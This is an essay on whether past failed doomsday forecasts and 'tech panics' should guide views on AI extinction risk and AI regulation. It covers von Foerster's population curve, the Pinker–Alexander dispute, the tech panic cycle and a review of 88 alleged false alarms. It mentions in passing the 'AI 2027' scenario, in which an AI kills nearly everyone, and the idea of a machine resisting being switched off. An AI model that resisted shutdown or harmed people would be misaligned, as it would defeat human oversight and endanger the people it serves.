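### Forecasts of the end of civilisation

Earlier forecasts that civilisation would end are a closer comparison for AI doom than coffee is. The date predicted by one of them has just arrived. In 1960 the journal *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", by Heinz von Foerster and two of his students. They argued that the human population was growing faster than exponentially. In their formula, population was roughly proportional to one divided by the time left before the date, so it doubled whenever the remaining time halved and became infinite on the date itself. They wrote that people would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

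According to Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), the forecast looked remarkably accurate until around 1993, when population began to fall behind it. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, and the day passed without incident. So a curve that fits the facts for over thirty years can still be wrong about the disaster it predicts.

The political scientist John Mueller collects other failed forecasts in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026). He quotes the prediction made after the First World War that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, and Hans Morgenthau's statement in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear war that nothing could prevent. When these fears subsided, Mueller says, the alarmists moved on to Japan, China and terrorism, and were finally left with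 AI.

Mueller's list combines different kinds of failed forecast. Fear of Japan's economy was not much like fear of extinction, and Morgenthau was wrong about whether a nuclear war would happen, which is different from being wrong about its effects. Mueller also endorses the view that societies can restrain a dangerous innovation once they decide to. If so, fear may be part of why they decided to, and some of the forecasts may have failed partly because people acted on them.

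He has a sharper complaint about how people now express their fears. Morgenthau at least made a prediction that could turn out false. Someone who gives AI a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade can claim to have been 90% right if humanity survives. The complaint is fair. Suppose a person is evenly divided between the view that the risk is 10% and the view that it is zero. Ten uneventful years should lower their confidence in the 10% view only from 50% to about 47%, because survival was likely on that view too. Normally one would test a forecaster by checking whether about one in ten of their many 10% forecasts came true, but nobody can do that with human extinction.

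Ben Landau-Taylor gives a more careful history in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published in Palladium. He finds that popular fear of technology destroying civilisation began only after the First World War. The Industrial Revolution produced no such popular fear, and when Victorian intellectuals worried that coal would run out, the public took little notice. This weakens the claim that people have always reacted to new technology by predicting the end of the world. They have often predicted ruined morals and lost jobs, but popular predictions of technological doomsday are about a century old.

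Since then, Landau-Taylor says, the public has feared ever deadlier weapons, worldwide radiation, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming. In each case, thinkers described something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and popularisers then turned "possible in principle" into "happening soon". People gave each apocalypse twenty or thirty years and then lost interest. He thinks AI doom follows the same pattern and that the technology of 2026 does not seem especially close to destroying civilisation.

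Even if all seven of these earlier forecasts failed, seven is a small sample. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way of estimating a probability from a short record, adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of trials. Counting a forecast that came true as a success, it gives (0 + 1)/(7 + 2), or about an 11% chance that the next forecast comes true. For 200 technologies that didn't destroy civilisation, the same rule gives about a 0.5% chance that the next one will. I wouldn't rely on either figure, since the rule assumes that every success rate was equally likely to begin with, but the difference between them shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of reference class.

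Some of the seven predictions also can't clearly be counted as failures. Scientists still argue about nuclear winter, which would happen only after a nuclear war, and the outcome of global warming is still unknown. Landau-Taylor credits industry with solving pollution, but he also says that most wealthy countries made cleaner equipment compulsory in the 1970s, and governments wouldn't have done that unless people were worried about pollution. He concedes that we need to judge each prediction on its technical merits and that the power to destroy has grown since 1918. His history is a good reason to check whether a case for AI doom is missing steps, but it can't show that any are missing.

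### Why nobody can record a correct extinction forecast

The record of failed forecasts has a further defect when the forecast is of extinction, because no one survives to record a correct one. If people on 100 planets kept predicting their own extinction and were always wrong, historians on all 100 could point to an unbroken series of failures. If half of the planets were destroyed as predicted, historians on each of the other 50 could still point to the same unbroken series.

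Philosophers disagree about how far this argument holds. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen. The prisoner should suspect that they meant to miss, even though he wouldn't be there to wonder about it if they had hit him. By the same reasoning, our long survival may be some evidence that the risks were low.

Survivorship bias also explains away fewer of the failed forecasts than people who fear AI doom might like. Most of the forecasts on Mueller's and Landau-Taylor's lists were of great wars, famine or the collapse of society, which would have left plenty of witnesses. We can therefore count these forecasts fairly, and many of them were wrong. The count should also include the disasters that did happen, such as the Black Death and the Second World War.

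### Warnings from builders and the records of forecasters

The answer changes again if the reference class is warnings by people who helped build the technology, since they usually understand it and often have reasons to keep quiet. Suppose, again only for illustration, that builders warn about 50% of dangerous technologies and 5% of harmless ones. Their warning would then raise the probability of danger from 5% to about 34%.

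The real cases are few and mixed. Szilard was right in the 1930s that physicists could make an atomic bomb. In 1950 he popularised the idea of a cobalt bomb, designed to spread long-lasting fallout, and people came to fear that it could kill everyone on earth. Nobody built one, and Landau-Taylor says the weather would have spread the fallout too unevenly to cover the globe. In 1974, biologists who had developed genetic engineering paused some of their own experiments, and the dangers proved much smaller than they had feared. Eric Drexler, the leading early advocate of molecular nanotechnology, warned in 1986 of tiny machines that could copy themselves without limit. These proved so difficult to engineer that nobody built them.

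Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. He adds that the heads of the AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies. This is decent evidence that the fear is sincere and that people who know about AI share it. But being able to build a system doesn't make someone good at predicting what it will do to the world. The philosopher Carissa Véliz calls our record of predicting technological disruptions "abysmal" (Véliz (2026), in *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*). If she is right, we should also be less confident in predictions that AI will be safe.

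One can also set aside older technologies and ask who has been right about AI so far. Alexander and Steven Pinker, one of the Archive's admirers, quarreled partly over this question. In September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), saying that such debates are a spectator sport, and repeated his view that most doom scenarios are preposterous. Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) by reviewing Pinker's record on AI. In 2019 Pinker had doubted that AI would get much smarter. In 2022 he doubted that larger models would stop failing at sums like adding one trophy to two. In 2023 he noted that chatbots couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and said of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". The next models could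 add up the trophies, and by the time Alexander wrote, an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) criticizes Alexander's own forecasts. Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three, and he co-wrote "AI 2027", a scenario published in 2025 in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker remarks that 2027, the year Alexander and his co-authors thought most likely, is about six weeks away. But they gave that year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, and the passage Pinker quotes puts the killing in mid-2030. His criticism of such probabilities as "moods with decimal points", quoted in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), is stronger. Robbins also points out that the two men agree that AI is dangerous and needs regulation.

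Bregman argues from track records at greater length. The engineer Dan Luu checked 26 predictions by Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry, and found all but one wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of "AI 2027", correctly predicted in 2021 that within five years AI agents would use the web and carry out tasks unaided, and that chatbots would have hundreds of millions of regular users. In November 2026 the research group METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that roughly 80% of the speed-up came from AI.

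Bregman compares a very bad sceptic with a very good worrier, which is as selective as the Archive's choice of clippings. Some of the people who now warn about AI once took the dangers of nanotechnology just as seriously. The successful predictions he lists are also, as he grants, about what AI can do. Von Foerster's curve was accurate for three decades, but its doomsday prediction was wrong. Still, people who thought AI doom unlikely because machines would never become very capable have lost that reason. The sceptics' mistakes don't undermine the view that very capable machines will remain under human control.

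A proper count of past warnings would help more than any of these selections. A proposal among effective altruists would pay researchers up to $20,000 to compile a dataset of past claims that a new technology would bring catastrophe. The dataset would record whether several people working on the technology thought it dangerous, and whether the warning could have withstood scrutiny at the time. The second question would be harder to answer, because the researchers would already know what happened. No such dataset seems to exist. The closest is a review of 88 alleged false alarms, which comes up in the debate over regulation.

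## The argument in debates over AI regulation

Lawmakers have to decide what to do about AI before anyone has a full count of past warnings. Opponents of new rules have often told them to treat the present alarm as one more panic and let it pass. The most developed version of this advice is Grady and Castro's *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, published in May 2023 by the Center for Data Innovation, an arm of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. Grady and Castro described a "tech panic cycle" and asked lawmakers to hold off on any new law aimed directly at generative AI until the cycle had finished.

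### The tech panic cycle

The cycle has four stages. In "Trusting Beginnings", few people outside the field know the technology, and fear stays low until critics start describing harms it might do. During "Rising Panic", politicians repeat the fears in hearings and draft laws, threatened industries join in, and journalists compete for the most alarming story. Grady and Castro call the peak of this stage the "height of hysteria". "Deflating Fears" begins once ordinary people use the technology and like it. In "Moving On", people laugh at the old fears and the critics turn to new ones. Grady and Castro placed generative AI in the second stage, just short of the peak, and advised lawmakers to wait for the fourth.

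Their historical cases are printed books, recorded sound and film. American newspapers of the 1880s blamed dime novels when boys ran away from home. In the 1920s newspapers blamed jazz for murder and suicide, and a Heidelberg physician blamed the jazz age for tooth decay. Herbert Samuel, the British home secretary, said in 1916 that films were responsible for much of the rise in juvenile delinquency. In 1932, as home secretary again, he told Parliament that the cinema prevented more crime than it caused.

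These cases are relevant to some fears about generative AI. Artists who worry that image generators will devalue their work are in much the same position as the musicians who worried about records. Grady and Castro chose the three cases because each invention made new kinds of content cheap to produce. But they also list "the end of humanity" among the fears they are answering, and the cases have little to do with that fear, since nobody argued that a phonograph might resist being switched off.

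Castro and Alan McQuinn had already published the same four stages in 2015 as the "privacy panic cycle". ITIF (2015) presents it as a counterpart to the "hype cycle", the research firm Gartner's account of how excitement about a new technology rises and falls. Its examples were photography, the transistor and RFID tags, the small radio labels that let shops track goods. The curve in both reports is a sketch based on a few technologies that people had already accepted, so every example ends in acceptance. Asbestos would have been a counterexample, because fear of it kept rising until governments banned it.

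The stages have no fixed length either. Grady and Castro say that fear of printing stayed low from Gutenberg until about 1817, when Coleridge complained about the multitude of books, and that the hysteria over novels peaked between 1863 and 1897, so a lawmaker who took their advice in 1822 would have had to wait until the twentieth century.

It is also hard to think of anything that would count against the cycle, since it has a stage for rising fear and a stage for falling fear. If people remain worried after years of use, or a scandal proves some of them right, Grady and Castro can call it a "micropanic". The cycle does make one testable prediction, that fear declines as the public gets used to a technology, but so far that prediction has done badly. ChatGPT had already reached 100 million users when Grady and Castro wrote, and many more people use chatbots now. Yet *AI Moral Panic Demands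 Leadership, Not Pandering* (Hammer, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI had the potential to "destroy humanity". A defender can say that the peak has merely come later than expected, which may be right, but the same defence would be available in any year.

Grady and Castro are fairer to past concerns than their stages suggest. They grant that some were legitimate, and that a harm that never arrived may still have been a real risk, because "society and markets often adapted to mitigate risks". But societies adapt partly by passing laws, as one of their own cases shows. The composer John Philip Sousa made some silly predictions about what records would do to singing, but he also complained that record makers paid composers nothing, which Grady and Castro accept was reasonable. Congress gave composers a royalty in 1909. On Grady and Castro's timeline, the panic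 over recorded sound didn't reach its last stage until the 1940s, so a Congress that followed their advice would have left composers unpaid for another thirty years.

### Technopanics and threat inflation

Adam Thierer, now at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has developed this idea more than any other scholar. In *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, Thierer (2013) uses "technopanic" to mean an intense public, political and academic reaction to a new technology, especially one that young people use. He borrows "threat inflation" from foreign policy scholars, who use it for cases where elites stir up more concern about a threat than "a disinterested analysis would justify". He opposes the precautionary principle, which he understands as restricting a technology in advance because of harms it might do, and prefers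 to let people experiment, learn and adapt.

Thierer's method is better than the cycle because it examines the argument for each fear. For example, some people argue that governments should restrict violent video games because they make children violent. Thierer objects that the evidence for this effect is disputed, that a violent child's upbringing and mental state also matter, that children react differently, and that parents can manage what their children play without a ban. None of these objections depends on past fears about comic books. By definition, calling a threat inflated also requires first estimating how large it is.

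In Technology Liberation Front's *New ITIF Study on “Privacy Panics”* (2015), he praised Castro and McQuinn's report but complained that they never said which privacy harm would be serious enough to justify alarm, and he admitted that he had the same problem. Castro and McQuinn had listed connected cars among the current panics. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission accused General Motors of selling data on drivers' locations and driving habits without their proper consent.

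### From the pause letter to the alarm of 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked AI labs in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thierer wrote on Technology Liberation Front that an AI technopanic was growing faster than any he had seen in 31 years of covering technology policy.

Bailey (2023) answered the letter with a list of failed predictions in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*. In 1963 the philosopher Bertrand Russell put the odds at three to one against humanity surviving the century. In 1968 Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. S. Dillon Ripley of the Smithsonian Institution expected 75 percent of animal species to be extinct by 2000, and the geologist Colin Campbell thought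 that oil production would peak around 2022, possibly leading to human extinction. Bailey concluded that people should take fears about AI "with a grain of salt".

Only Russell was talking about a dangerous technology. The others were predicting shortages or the loss of wildlife, and they were wrong for reasons that don't apply to AI, such as higher crop yields. Bailey's argument about foresight is better. The letter said labs should develop powerful systems only once they were confident the effects would be positive, and he replied that people are too bad at prediction to meet that standard. He may be right, but that would also make people bad at predicting that a system will be safe. His alternative is to learn by trial and error, which again works only if the errors are survivable.

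James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies goes further in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, calling AI the latest in a series of panics that have all proved wrong. One of his examples is a pundit's 2019 warning that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions. Lewis replies that Covid-19 killed 7 million over three years. That figure counts only officially reported deaths, and the World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. The pundit may have exaggerated, but the warning is a poor example of a false alarm because it came within months of the worst pandemic in a century.

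In 2024 the debate moved to California, where the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the most expensive AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Techdirt's *Gavin Newsom Vetoes Terrible AI Bill 1047, But Brace For Something Worse* blamed the bill on "a raging tech moral panic", in which people attack new technology because they are used to society's older problems and don't want to do the hard work of fixing them. Newsom's own objection was more specific, and someone could share it and still think the danger was real. According to Fortune (2024), he wrote that the bill imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them, and he wanted rules for high-risk uses instead.

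Thierer used a different kind of history to argue about state AI laws. In 2025 House Republicans tried to stop states from enforcing these laws, first through a budget bill provision that the Senate removed, and again in November. R Street Institute's *AI laws could stifle innovation, but broad preemption would be 'reckless'* reports that Thierer told a House subcommittee in September that Congress should follow the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred states from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years. Because this compares policies, it bears more directly on what Congress should do than a comparison of fears. The comparison is limited, though, because a pause on new taxes doesn't remove protections against accidents, as blocking state AI laws could. Drawing on the history of earlier technologies, Carnegie Endowment (2025) adds that Congress usually sets a federal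 rule when it overrides state ones.

Comparisons with past panics became common in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction. President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a hoax and compared it to warnings about climate change, according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster': Trump rejects AI danger warnings* (2026). Hanson (2026), in *AI and the Same Old Politicized Hysteria*, described the alarm as one of many politicised doomsday warnings. He also dismissed calls for an AI treaty by listing failed agreements, from the League of Nations to the Paris climate accord. His list omits the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which governments phased out most of the chemicals destroying the ozone layer.

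Hammer compared the alarm to the Salem witch trials and called it "digital COVID". The title of Lind (2026), *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, also makes the COVID comparison. Unlike witches, the virus was real, and Hammer objects to the lockdowns, school closures and mask mandates. Even if he is right about all three, the lesson would be to choose better measures against AI risks, not that the risks are imaginary.

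*The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective* (Smith, 2026) compares fear of AI to the millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because they stored years as two digits. Very little went wrong that day, which could mean either that the alarm was false or that the warning led people to fix the problem in time. Governments and companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, but historians still argue about how much the repairs achieved, since countries that did far less also had few failures.

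### The 88 alleged false alarms

Steffen Foss Hansen, Martin Krayer von Krauss and Joel Tickner tried to settle such questions case by case in a 2007 review, which Hansen and Tickner updated for the European Environment Agency in 2013. They collected 88 cases in which someone had claimed that regulators overreacted to a health or environmental danger, and sorted them into six groups. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk was not there.

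| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Asbestos in schools |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three genuine false alarms were the American warning labels on saccharin, the long refusal to approve irradiated food, and a decision in 1971 to plant extra corn against a blight that did much less damage than expected. Food irradiation was the only case in which regulators held back a new technology.

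The count of four false alarms in 88 cases leaves out some false fears. The MMR scare was false, and it led British parents to leave their children unvaccinated, but it doesn't count here because no regulator restricted the vaccine. The standard of proof also lowers the count, since a case stays unsettled until scientists are fairly confident that there is no harm. If all 32 unsettled cases and all 11 unregulated ones were false alarms, the total would be 47, more than half. That is too high, because the unregulated group includes the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. Still, the count depends heavily on how a false alarm is defined.

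The researchers also didn't sample their cases. They searched for phrases such as "over-regulation" and "health scares" and interviewed experts, but most of the list came from a few books critical of regulation. The researchers favour precaution and admit that others might sort the cases differently. They conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings, but the review can't establish this because they didn't count missed warnings.

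The more useful result is the 28 cases that critics of regulation had offered as examples of overreaction but that were real risks. They include lung cancer from second-hand smoke, PCBs, acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming, which Trump chose as his comparison. Bailey edited a 2002 book called *Global Warming and Other Eco-Myths* but accepted in 2005 that the warming was real. So a list of supposed false alarms needs checking before anyone uses it as a track record, even if a well-informed person compiled it.

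### What each mistake costs

Even if lawmakers knew exactly how many alarms were false, they would still need to compare the cost of unnecessary precautions with the cost of ignoring a real danger. Suppose they face 100 alarms, of which 95 are false. Precautions cost $10 billion each time, and a real danger does $1 trillion of damage if nobody guards against it. If lawmakers act on every alarm and the precautions work, they spend $1 trillion. If they ignore every alarm, the five real dangers cost $5 trillion. Acting on every alarm is therefore the better policy, even though 95 of the 100 precautions are unnecessary.

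The result reverses if precautions cost $100 billion each, because acting on every alarm then costs $10 trillion. In general, a precaution is worth taking when the probability of danger exceeds the precaution's cost divided by the damage it would prevent. That threshold is 1% in the first case and 10% in the second. If the precaution prevents only a fifth of the damage, the thresholds rise to 5% and 50%.

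Optimists can reply that people who favour precaution underestimate the harm it does. The response to a false alarm over swine flu killed people in 1976. After a soldier died at Fort Dix, President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, and 40 million people had the injection before doctors linked it to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they had reported 107 cases and six deaths, and the feared epidemic never came. Rules that slow growth also do harm. If they cut a country's annual growth from 2% to 1.5% for twenty years, its output ends up about 9% lower, leaving less money for hospitals and everything else. Lewis adds that the poor would suffer more from this than elites. If AI would speed up the search for new medicines, some patients would also die because it was delayed.

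Hansen and Tickner answer that governments can catch overregulation quickly, but their own example of food irradiation suggests otherwise. US regulators withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968 and didn't approve any more foods until the 1980s. A pause on AI that was meant to be temporary might last just as long.

These are good reasons to prefer cheap and reversible precautions, such as safety tests and incident reports, over a general ban, but not to ignore the alarm. In 1976 one member of the government's vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. Officials thought distribution would then take too long. In hindsight the committee member was right, but with a faster and deadlier virus his plan could have been a disaster. Whether lawmakers can safely wait for a panic about AI to end similarly depends on how much warning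 they would get and how quickly they could act on it.

Extinction would be so damaging that even a tiny probability of it would be enough to justify restrictions. Taken literally, this reasoning would justify restricting almost anything someone could tell a frightening story about, so people who want restrictions still need evidence that the danger is credible and that their proposal would reduce it. Grady and Castro object that a pause would let America's adversaries push ahead. If those adversaries were also more careless, a pause by one country could increase the danger.

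### Rules that followed the fear

Some feared technologies are safe today because people were afraid of them and governments responded. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which preserve bacon, could form chemicals that cause cancer. A ban would have increased the risk of botulism, so in 1978 the US Department of Agriculture told producers to use less nitrite and to add a compound related to vitamin C that blocks the reaction. Within a year of the department starting to monitor bacon, nearly all of it had no detectable amounts of the chemicals. Critics later called the episode one of the greatest unfounded health scares of recent times. The bacon on sale in 1980 might well have seemed to support them, because producers had already changed how they made it.

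Even Lewis accepts one example of this kind. He says that nuclear weapons are the only technology that could cause an existential catastrophe, and that the risk has fallen because countries dismantled much of their arsenals. They did so largely under treaties, after decades of public fear. Lewis doesn't want comparable controls on AI, because he thinks AI poses no comparable danger, but that is a claim about AI that the history of panics can't establish.

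Like Pinker, some others who reject the panic still accept the need for rules. Hammer calls some specific regulations "desirable, even necessary". Lind would rely mainly on existing law, modified where necessary, because he sees AI as a tool whose uses in medicine, commerce and defence are too different for a single law. This approach makes sense for a faulty medical device, since the threat of being sued gives the manufacturer a reason to be careful, and a court can compensate the patient. It is much less suitable for a danger that could kill everyone, because nobody would be left to sue.
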